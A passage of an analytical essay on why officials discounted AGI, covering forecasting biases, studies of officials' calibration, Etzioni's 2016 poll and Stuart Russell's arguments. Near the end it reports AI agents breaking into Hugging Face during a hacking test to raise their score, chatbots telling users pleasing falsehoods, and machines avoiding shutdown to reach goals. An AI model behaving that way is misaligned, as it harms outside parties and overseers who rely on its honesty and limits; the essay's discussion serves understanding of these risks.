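- **Constant doubling time:** The horizon multiplied by 5.33, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. Another 73 days is 0.65 of a doubling, and 320 × 2^0.65 is about 500.

METR reported 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Anthropic released that day. Assuming a constant doubling time gave the better forecast, but even that was too low. METR revised its method between publishing the 320 and 719 figures, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the revision lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, so it doesn't explain why the new figure was so high. A single model may also do unusually well.

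The two methods give very different answers over longer periods. For November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5, the straight line gives about 670 minutes and the constant doubling time about 3,000. An official who extrapolates in a straight line would be badly unprepared if the doubling continued. But exponential growth eventually ends, and someone who has learned to distrust straight lines may project it long past the point where it flattens.

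Other biases affect how much people care about a danger, however likely they think it is. One is scope neglect, a failure to respond to the size of a problem. In one study, three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. An official with this bias would plan no harder for a disaster that could kill a hundred million people than for one that could kill a million, even though the expected benefit of planning rises in proportion to the loss it might prevent.

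People also tend to judge both the benefits and the risks of a technology by their overall feeling about it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people who learned of a technology's benefits lowered their estimates of its risks, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Yudkowsky recalls that he expected more good from AI than from any other technology, and at first felt no anxiety about it. If the national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 associated AGI with national strength, the affect heuristic might help explain why they gave early dates for AGI but low probabilities of catastrophe. Nobody has tested whether they made that association.

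### Biases that favour belief

Adding details to a prediction cannot make it more probable, because every detail is one more thing that could be wrong. People often judge the detailed version more likely anyway, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman tested professional forecasters for it in July 1982, at a congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work.

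One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The more detailed prediction seemed more than three times as likely, although it could come true only if the simpler one did too.

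Tversky and Kahneman think the longer version seemed more likely because it included a plausible cause. People can easily imagine relations breaking down after an invasion, and this raises their estimate of both events happening. Since different people judged the two versions, no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers. Some of those who saw the shorter version may not have thought of Poland. That would still be a mistake, because a forecaster should consider the ways an event could happen without being reminded of them.

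A story about AI can have the same effect. Someone might find it far-fetched that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035, but believe an account in which a company automates its research, the resulting system copies itself onto rented computers, and the copies shut down a power grid. If each of these three steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the whole story has only a 12.5% chance. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. A good scenario can therefore persuade an official that AGI is worth examining, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely AGI is.

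Vivid dangers can attract more money than broader dangers that include them. In a 1993 study, Eric Johnson and colleagues asked groups of business students due to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. The average was $17.19 for the flight home, $13.90 for the flights both ways and $7.44 for the whole trip. A ministry might similarly spend more on defending against one memorable kind of AI attack than on emergency services that would help in any attack.

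Films can provide the vivid examples that experience lacks. Yudkowsky noticed that journalists who mention *The Terminator* usually seem to recall it as if it had already happened and might happen again, rather than as a prophecy. The availability heuristic could therefore make some people too ready to believe in dangerous machines, although it makes others dismiss them too easily.

People who build AI may also expect to finish sooner than they will. Roger Buehler and colleagues asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of completing an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, and only 45% by their 99% date. Yudkowsky admits that he once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most probably around 2018. By 2006 he thought this was "complete gibberish". But AI researchers' dates for HLMI have moved earlier since 2022,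 whereas they should have kept moving later if optimism about their own projects were the main influence.

The faulty reasoning behind the conjunction fallacy can also lead people to dismiss advanced AI. People underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. Suppose seven independent lines of research each have a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2040. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. An official who judges each one unlikely to succeed may wrongly conclude that AGI is unlikely. Detailed reassurances can mislead in the same way as detailed warnings. If someone says that companies will cooperate, regulators will notice any problem and engineers will have time to fix it, the reassurance holds only if all three predictions come true.

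### Whether officials are more biased than scientists

Scientists have these biases too, so a bias can explain why they differ from officials only if it is stronger in one group or the groups receive different information. For example, researchers see new AI systems every week, and many officials rarely see them. The availability heuristic could therefore lead researchers to expect AGI and officials to dismiss it, even if both groups relied on the heuristic equally.

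The largest study of officials' judgement is *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. Friedman analysed the answers of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four military colleges. They estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. In most classes, over 90% of the students took part, so the sample was not limited to enthusiasts.

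Statements that the officials thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When they were certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman graded their answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gives and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25.

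Most of the officials would have scored better by saying that they had no idea. They did know something, since the statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. For example, giving 90% to statements that are true 57% of the time produces an average score of 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.35.

Overconfidence would make sceptical officials too sure that AGI won't arrive and enthusiastic ones too sure that it will, so it doesn't necessarily lead officials to dismiss AGI. But Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked about. For example, he asked half of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such questions,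 they added up to 110%.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that officials instinctively reject strange possibilities. Friedman connects it to earlier findings that foreign-policy analysts overestimate the chance of changes to the status quo and exaggerate threats. If the same tendency applies to AI, officials would give too high a probability whether they were asked how likely AGI is to exist by 2035 or how likely it is not to. Wording affects researchers too, as their very different dates for HLMI and full automation of labour show.

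These figures are not a sound basis for correcting an official's forecast of AGI. Statements that the officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, but those were particular statements about world affairs. If someone gave AGI a 10% chance of first arriving in each of the next five decades, raising each chance to 32% would give an impossible total of 160%.

The officials were also answering quickly, without the research and review that go into an intelligence report. In a study Friedman cites, analysts in a Canadian government intelligence unit had been too cautious in their 1,514 forecasts. Official documents about AGI may therefore be more guarded than the people who wrote them. The officials' overconfidence was also easy to reduce. A randomly chosen group that spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' errors scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others.

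Friedman found that officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took the same survey as one of the classes, but he did not test scientists. Technical experts can be overconfident too. Yudkowsky describes a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer, and none of the ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance, and the engineers' errors were unrelated, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1%.

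Joshua Kertzer's meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, also suggests that officials think much like other people. He collected experiments run on both ordinary citizens and political elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) explains that he compared how much each experiment changed the two groups' answers. The effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%), after a correction for false positives from running many tests.

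Guntermann and Lenz found that this result survived many checks, but they also identified a serious weakness. Only 28 of the experiments significantly affected the public and only 30 affected the elites, and an experiment that changes nobody's answers can't show whether two groups respond differently. Among the 28 that affected the public, the elites responded significantly differently in 43%. That figure may be too high, because selecting experiments with clear effects on the public will include some where the public's response was large by chance.

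Kertzer also compared the foreign-policy opinions of elites and the public. The economics blog post *Are the elites worse than you think?* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) quotes his conclusion that many of the gaps come from "basic compositional differences" between the groups rather than expertise. After he adjusted for demographics, the two groups' opinions were much more alike. The same could be true of officials and AI researchers. For example, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI much sooner than those with first degrees from North America. The Pentagon presumably employs few people with degrees from Asia, so its staff might give later dates than AI researchers even if working in government had no effect on their judgement.

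The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides more direct evidence about AI, though its participants were not chosen to represent officials. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Like many officials, superforecasters have to judge technical fields in which they aren't specialists. Four of the AI questions have now been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

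| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

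Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Both also expected much more progress than happened in producing cheap green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts. General improvements in language models contributed to all four AI results, which makes the results better evidence that people failed to foresee one large change than that they made four separate mistakes.

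Across all 38 settled questions in the tournament, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Expecting the status quo to continue is therefore often sensible, even though it produced poor forecasts about AI.

The tournament doesn't settle who is right about the more distant future. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly. In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. At least one group must be badly wrong, but their records so far don't show which. Superforecasters aren't always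 more sceptical about AI than experts are. By 2026, the institute's superforecasters expected faster progress on software tasks than its experts did.

### Explanations that don't depend on bias

Long-standing cognitive biases can't, on their own, explain why officials' attention to AGI grew so much between 2016 and 2026. Officials' circumstances and the information they receive can change much faster than these biases do.

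Fear of ridicule may keep officials from raising AGI at work, and the smoke experiment shows how this could make a whole department look dismissive. Most people who were alone reported the smoke, so those who sat still in a group could probably recognise the danger too. Likewise, every official in a room might privately think that AGI deserves examination and assume from the silence that nobody else does. If fear of ridicule is important, we would expect officials to be noticeably more open in confidential surveys than in public, and to speak up once a respected colleague has.

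Short terms of office could also discourage preparation. Hale, the imaginary official from earlier, gives AGI a 10% chance by 2040, and puts the benefit of planning at 3 units (0.10 × 100 × 0.30) and its cost at 1. If the chance is spread evenly over the 14 years from 2026, it is about 1.4% during a two-year posting. A colleague who agrees with Hale about every fact but counts only what happens during the posting would put the benefit at about 0.4 units (0.014 × 100 × 0.30), which is less than the cost, and so would do nothing.

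Officials also get little credit for preventing disasters. Yudkowsky quotes the writer Nassim Taleb's point that people can easily see the cost of a precaution but often can't tell whether it worked. An official whose plan prevents a disaster may look as if they wasted money on one that was never going to happen. If short terms and poor rewards explain the neglect of AGI, we would expect career civil servants to prepare for it more than political appointees do, and both groups to neglect other distant dangers, such as pandemics.

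A lack of technical staff may matter more than cognitive bias. A department that can't tell a real advance from advertising has to rely on outsiders, and its opinion will change when it relies on different ones. An official who deferred to JASON in 2017 and to AI companies in 2026 could have gone from doubting AGI to expecting it soon without becoming any more or less biased. This explains the change over the decade better than a fixed reluctance to imagine new things.

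Researchers have their own reasons to sound open or sceptical. De Spiegeleire and colleagues date the two AI winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93. Memories of the funding lost in those years may help explain why many academics avoided speculating about human-level machines, whatever they privately expected.

Company researchers often face the opposite incentive. Their employers raise money from investors who hope for enormous profits, and a researcher with shares in the company benefits if people believe AGI is near. Researchers who study AI's dangers may also find grants easier to get when the public is worried. These incentives could explain why company researchers and academics disagree so much, but company researchers also see unreleased systems before anyone else. Their predictions that AGI will arrive early might come from self-interest, better information or both.

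Self-interest can also bias people's beliefs. Yudkowsky credits the psychologist Thomas Gilovich with the observation that people tend to ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a conclusion they like, but whether it forces them to believe one they dislike. A researcher whose salary depends on AGI may sincerely come to expect it, and an official whose career depends on aircraft carriers may sincerely come to doubt it. Confidential surveys can reveal hidden opinions, but they can't remove the influence of self-interest on what people believe.

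### Why a biased belief can still be true

Showing that someone is biased gives you a reason to put less weight on their opinion, but it doesn't make the opposite opinion more likely. Suppose you give AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and an expert then tells you that it won't. If the expert would say this 90% of the time when AGI was not coming and 60% of the time when it was, you should lower your estimate:

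0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 22%

Now suppose you discover that the expert thinks all talk of AGI is absurd, and would say 90% of the time that it wasn't coming, whether or not it was. Their opinion is then no evidence either way, so you should go back to 30%, but no higher. The same reasoning applies to an enthusiast who would predict AGI whatever the evidence.

A critic can find a bias to explain almost any view of AGI. The critic can accuse an official who expects it late of status quo bias, or one who expects it early of being swayed by a vivid story. If someone changes their mind after a product launch, the critic can say they are giving too much weight to a recent event, and if they don't, that they are ignoring evidence. Yudkowsky warns that people who learn about biases may use that knowledge only against their opponents, and so become slower to change their own minds. Even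 the finding that experts who know less about AI safety are less worried doesn't show that the worry is justified.

Yudkowsky recommends looking for factual errors before psychological ones. In its 2017 report, JASON looked for progress towards AGI in the wrong part of the field. The report may also reflect status quo bias, but that is harder to show because nobody can now establish how JASON's members reached their conclusions.

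## The science fiction objection and Russell's replies

Whether officials were wrong to set advanced AI aside depends more on their reasons than on their psychology. One common reason is the belief that intelligent machines belong to science fiction. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has been answering this objection for more than a decade. In 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" could be "our worst mistake in history".

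### The argument from fiction

Written out in full, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

- Machines with general or superhuman intelligence are a theme of fiction.
- The themes of fiction are poor guides to the future.
- Therefore, serious people may ignore such machines.

Both premises are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Novelists pick subjects that make good stories, so their choices are weak evidence either way. They have written about time travel, which nobody has achieved, and about atomic bombs, which H. G. Wells described in a 1914 novel, decades before they existed.

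Someone might answer that most inventions in fiction never arrive, and that this should count for something. Suppose you give a technology a 20% chance of arriving and then learn that novelists have written about it. If they write in advance about 50% of the technologies that arrive and 90% of those that never do, you should lower your estimate to 12%:

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 12%

These figures are invented and rather unkind to novelists, but they still leave a one-in-eight chance, which a defence ministry wouldn't normally ignore.

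The objection does work against people whose only reason for expecting AGI is a film, and some of the public argument in 2014 was about people like that. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), a talk for the online magazine Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier praised AI as a set of techniques but attacked what he called its mythology. He thought that technical people had recreated religion, with a coming threshold after which a new being gains supreme power. MIRI, in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), complained that some contributors to the discussion had misunderstood the usual case for worrying about AI. Those contributors had probably not had time to read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had just come out.

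Russell joined the same discussion with a short essay, "Of Myths and Moonshine". He conceded that many arguments for worrying about AI had been unconvincing, especially those that relied on computers getting steadily faster or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. But he complained that the critics were answering these arguments and ignoring better ones.

People who call advanced AI science fiction often have a better argument in mind. They may mean that nobody can build it, that it is too far off to matter, or that it would be dangerous only if it were conscious and malicious. In October 2026, Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and a professor emeritus at Russell's university, told the French newspaper *Libération* that superintelligence was not absurd but was "a science-fiction term". *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) reports that he then gave a reason.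 Jordan described the Nobel physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton as believing that researchers understand how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can combine what many copies learn. He found none of these steps credible. Hinton's supporters can dispute each of these points, but the science fiction label gives them no specific claim to answer.

### Rutherford's moonshine

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that superhuman machines might be centuries away. Russell replied in his 2014 essay that an expert can call something impossible only hours before someone has the idea that makes it possible. He gave the example of nuclear power. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the prospect of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom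 that absorbs a neutron releases more than one, so that the process sustains itself.

The hours between Rutherford's remark and Szilard's idea are a little misleading, because Szilard had thought of a mechanism but didn't know of an element in which it would work, and nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission. He demonstrated the fission of uranium by neutrons on 3 March 1939, five and a half years after Rutherford's remark. That is still uncomfortably fast for a government, since many warships take longer to design and build.

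A more serious weakness is that Rutherford's remark, like Fermi's "Nuts!", is a single case that people retell because it turned out wrong. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), a blog review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, opens with a half-serious law by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". Testing the law would require collecting all such verdicts, including the forgotten ones about machines that never worked. If experts had dismissed 1,000 inventions as impossible and ten had then arrived, Rutherford's mistake would be one of the ten, but Clarke's law would be wrong 99% of the time.

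There are also well-known counterexamples. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrongly predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Physicists have pursued fusion power since the 1950s, and no power station sells it yet. Russell's essay compares making AI safe with containing a fusion reaction. The comparison is fair, but fusion's slow progress is not encouraging for anyone who expects AGI on schedule.

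Russell writes that the story doesn't prove AI will be the end of the world, any more than it proves that "gray goo" (runaway self-copying nanomachines) will be. The story is a good reply to someone who treats an expert's "never" as final, such as the analyst who told Motherboard in 2017 that AGI was "not even possible". But it gives no reason to think AGI is more likely than other things experts have dismissed.

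Russell has a better reply to the claim that superhuman AI is impossible. He makes it in *Human Compatible* (2019) and in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which he adapted from the book's chapter on the AI debate for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The article criticizes a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford University, which said that, unlike in films, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell objects that the report offered no evidence, and asks what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He compares the statement to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

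This is a strong reply to anyone who says that superhuman AI breaks a law of nature. But an arrangement of atoms can be possible without engineers ever finding it. Russell also reads a lot into the AI100 sentence, since someone can doubt that there will ever be a race of robots like those in films without thinking that human-level AI is impossible. He suspects that the report was a defense of the field motivated by tribal loyalty. He may be right, but he objects when critics make similar guesses about the motives of people who worry about AI.

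Some critics say the idea of superhuman intelligence makes no sense. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning it would mean nothing to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. A machine could have similar power over people without being better than them at everything.

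### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". His comparison implies that the problem could arise one day but is too remote to deserve attention now.

Russell replies that the right time to start working on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to respond. A deflection project that took 40 years would have to start by 2029.

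Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had made a similar point in 2014. They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. They thought humanity would hardly tell the aliens to call when they got here and promise to leave the lights on, but that people were responding to AI in more or less this way.

Both analogies depend on knowledge that nobody has about AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and the aliens have announced that they are coming. The date of AGI is uncertain, but uncertainty alone isn't a reason to wait. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042. On that estimate, a sixteen-year safety project that started in 2026 would have only an even chance of finishing before HLMI arrived.

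The asteroid is also a problem engineers can start working on, because they know what an asteroid is. Nobody knows the design of AGI, which is why the imaginary Okafor thinks planning for it is useless. Ng's comparison is strongest when read this way, since someone who tried to relieve overcrowding on Mars today wouldn't know where the cities would be. Russell's asteroid example shows that a distant date is a bad reason to wait, but it doesn't show that early work on AI would achieve anything.

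Russell also replies to Ng that the Mars comparison sounds persuasive partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggests a better comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe, drink or eat when they arrive.

Somebody planning that trip would surely think about air, because the first passengers would die without it. Companies likewise have a commercial reason to fix an AI system that doesn't do what customers want. This should lead them to fix faults that appear early and annoy paying customers. It helps less with the faults that worry Russell, which appear only once a system is powerful enough for them to matter.

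Lanier raised a better objection to short timelines. He thought it absurd to conclude from rapid progress that the goal must be close when nobody knows how far away it is. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates for AGI, but it is an equally good reason to distrust confident claims that AGI is remote.

Russell's own experience shows how hard it is to judge how far off advances in AI are. He told the Estonian public broadcaster, in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, that the 2020 edition of his textbook already described the main technology behind today's chatbots and gave examples of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At the time, nobody expected the statements in such text to be true. The model just strung together grammatical sentences. Yet in February 2020 he told the Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics organisation in New York, that researchers would figure out language in the coming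 decade. ChatGPT appeared less than three years later. One good forecast doesn't make him a reliable forecaster, but it was a better guide than the comparison with Mars.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In 2016, the argument about distance became one about what experts believed. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, critics had once said that only cranks on the internet worried about AI. After Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk said they were worried, critics began to say that no real expert was. A reviewer in Prospect saw no particular reason to give much credence to Hawking's and Musk's warnings, since neither was an AI expert, but thought Russell took a careful approach.

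In March 2016, the AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. Fellows have usually contributed to the field for at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the only question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, which the survey defined in Bostrom's terms as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

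| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that 25 years was beyond the foreseeable horizon. News sites drew the same conclusion. Brown wrote in Inverse that superintelligent AI might keep "sci-fi fanatics" up at night, but that the survey suggested there was little to worry about.

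Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about a date and inferred from the answers what experts thought about a threat to humanity. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as evidence that experts weren't worried. Bostrom also thought the researchers in his own survey had given too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if most experts place them more than 25 years away.

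They also said that Müller and Bostrom's survey, unlike Etzioni's, had asked about harm. More than half of the respondents from the hundred most cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity overall. Müller and Bostrom say in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they ran their survey because some people were worried about such machines while others ignored them or considered them science fiction.

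Dafoe and Russell were right on their main point, that a poll about dates can't show whether people see a threat. Their argument was weaker when they presented Müller and Bostrom's figures as the opinion of the people who should know. Only 29 of the hundred most cited researchers had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as fifteen people. "Bad" also covers outcomes much milder than human extinction.

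They joked that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That would have been misleading too, since someone can expect a thing to happen without thinking it inevitable. In 2019 Russell wrote that, to his knowledge, the AI100 report was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly said that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. But the other 25%, twenty fellows, had already said in private that nobody would ever achieve superintelligence. "Never" is not quite the same as "impossible", but outright scepticism among senior researchers was more common than his remark suggests.

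Etzioni's poll does support a narrower claim, that few senior AI researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence within 25 years. Even this claim needs some caution, because 113 fellows didn't reply and "more than 25 years" could mean 2042 or 3000. The respondents were right about the first ten years, since no system had met Bostrom's definition by March 2026.

In a response on 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by the value of his data and said that the recent White House report had somewhat allayed his concern about how the media covered Bostrom's work. An official who read only the headline about Etzioni's poll would have believed that AI scientists had assessed the danger and found none, although the poll hadn't asked them to assess it.

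### Danger without consciousness

Film robots usually become conscious, resent people and rebel. If advanced AI were dangerous only in this way, someone could reasonably set the danger aside until a machine showed some sign of resentment. Russell rejects that assumption. In a *New York Times* article, which JL (2019) reposted in *What Happens When Superhuman AI Arrives?*, he wrote that the problem was a machine that makes better decisions than people do in pursuit of an objective that people gave it, not a humanoid robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate humans.

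Bostrom's research institute at Oxford, FHI, quoted Russell's 2014 version of this argument on its website. Russell argued that a written objective may not match what people value, because human values are very hard to specify. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can change, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may hate the result.

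For example, suppose an army uses a machine to plan a 600-kilometre supply run. The army cares about journey time, driver fatigue, fuel and wear on the trucks, but it tells the machine only to minimise the time, so n is 4 and k is 1. A human planner might choose 60 km/h and two hours of rest, which takes 12 hours. The machine chooses the trucks' top speed of 100 km/h and no rest, which takes six hours but exhausts the drivers and overworks the engines. It does this without malice or any feelings about the drivers. A rule requiring two hours of rest would reduce the drivers' fatigue, but somebody has to think of every such rule beforehand.

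An officer can reject a silly plan before the trucks leave, but Russell worries about systems that act on a huge scale and are so capable that people cannot check or undo what they do. The obvious answer is to switch them off, but Alan Turing, the founder of modern computer science, took limited comfort from this idea in 1951. He said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled. Russell goes further and says that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of the switch, so people could no more beat it that way than they could beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

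Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was directing AI research at Facebook at the time, objected that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replies that a machine with no fear of death would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't achieve its goal otherwise, an idea known as instrumental convergence. He also argues that greater intelligence won't give a machine better aims, just as making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

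Brooks thought that any program clever enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replies that the machine might understand this and still not count it as a problem, because the people who set its goals left those harms out. This answers Brooks's argument as stated, but Russell also calls the outcome inevitable, which is true only for a machine that single-mindedly pursues a fixed objective and whose best plan happens to hurt people. Brooks could reply that engineers should build a different kind of machine.

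Russell would agree, because he thinks giving machines a fixed objective is the mistake. He calls it "bad engineering" and wants machines that are never completely certain what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to accept correction. His argument therefore shows that one way of building AI becomes more dangerous as AI improves. Whether companies will build AI that way is an empirical question.

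Some evidence from existing systems supports Russell's argument. He told ERR Novaator that companies have trained chatbots to please their users, so the chatbots tell people what they want to hear even when it is false. The companies wanted helpful answers but rewarded answers that people liked. An incident in July 2026 was also closer to Russell's description than to *The Terminator*. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to improve their score. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

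Jordan describes the same incident differently. He says OpenAI ran rather stupid experiments, let the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged this behaviour, and that people then talked as if the agents had become self-aware and wanted to destroy humans. Like Russell, he blames bad engineering. The two Berkeley professors disagree about how much worse bad engineering could get, but neither attributes the incident to a conscious machine.

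### Russell's warnings in 2026

By 2026, Russell was complaining less that people thought AGI was fiction and more that governments were doing nothing about it. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February, he said governments were letting private companies play Russian roulette with every person on Earth, as Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026) reports. In September he told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that companies were practically begging governments to stop them, but that governments were offering tax breaks and data centres in return, "like they are not listening."

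Policymakers may have listened and disagreed, or believed the warning and wanted the technology anyway. Their responses may be flawed, but they have not always refused to take AI seriously. Nils Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after its release because of the hacking ability it had shown in tests, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell also told Gilman, who interviewed him for a podcast, that the White House was quietly discussing an approval system like the one for medicines.

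People still dismiss warnings about AI, now often by calling them advertising. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell said President Trump believed that the whole story about AI's risks was a hoax. Some people think companies exaggerate the danger to raise their share price. Russell replied that in 1951 Turing expected machines to take control, and there were no technology companies then for him to own shares in. This shows that the worry predates the financial motive, but people could still be exaggerating it for money now.

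Some of Russell's recent arguments are harder to test than his older ones. He told NDTV that people may not be able to understand the risk in advance, just as chimpanzees could not understand how humans might wipe them out with nuclear weapons. That could be true, but someone could say the same about any imagined superior being. He added that an AI system planning a catastrophe would choose an irreversible one, because a smaller one would lead governments to shut down the AI industry. If he is right, there might be no smaller disaster to warn people first.

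That doesn't fit easily with something he told Gilman. The chief executive of an AI company, whom Russell would not name, had told him that governments would act only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and that this was the best case. Russell suggested such a disaster might be a cyberattack that shut down a national power grid or froze a country's financial system for weeks. The two views are compatible only if the warning comes from a system too weak to plan that far ahead, or from people misusing one.

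Russell has also begun to describe scenarios that resemble the films he used to distance himself from. In another interview, NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he said that machines with a better knowledge of physics might turn off the sun for a few days, freezing the Earth and killing everyone in about 72 hours. He said they might instead remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, which would also stop them rusting. The first scenario is physically doubtful, because the oceans hold enough heat to keep the air from freezing for years. He also said that AI systems had "a very strong self-preservation instinct", though in 2019 he had explained that a machine would not need one.

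These remarks make his earlier reasoning easier to ignore, though they don't refute it, because the supply-run example is just as sound whether or not anyone can turn off the sun. The 2019 article will be more helpful to an official who is considering raising AGI at a meeting but is afraid of looking foolish.

### When a possibility is worth preparing for

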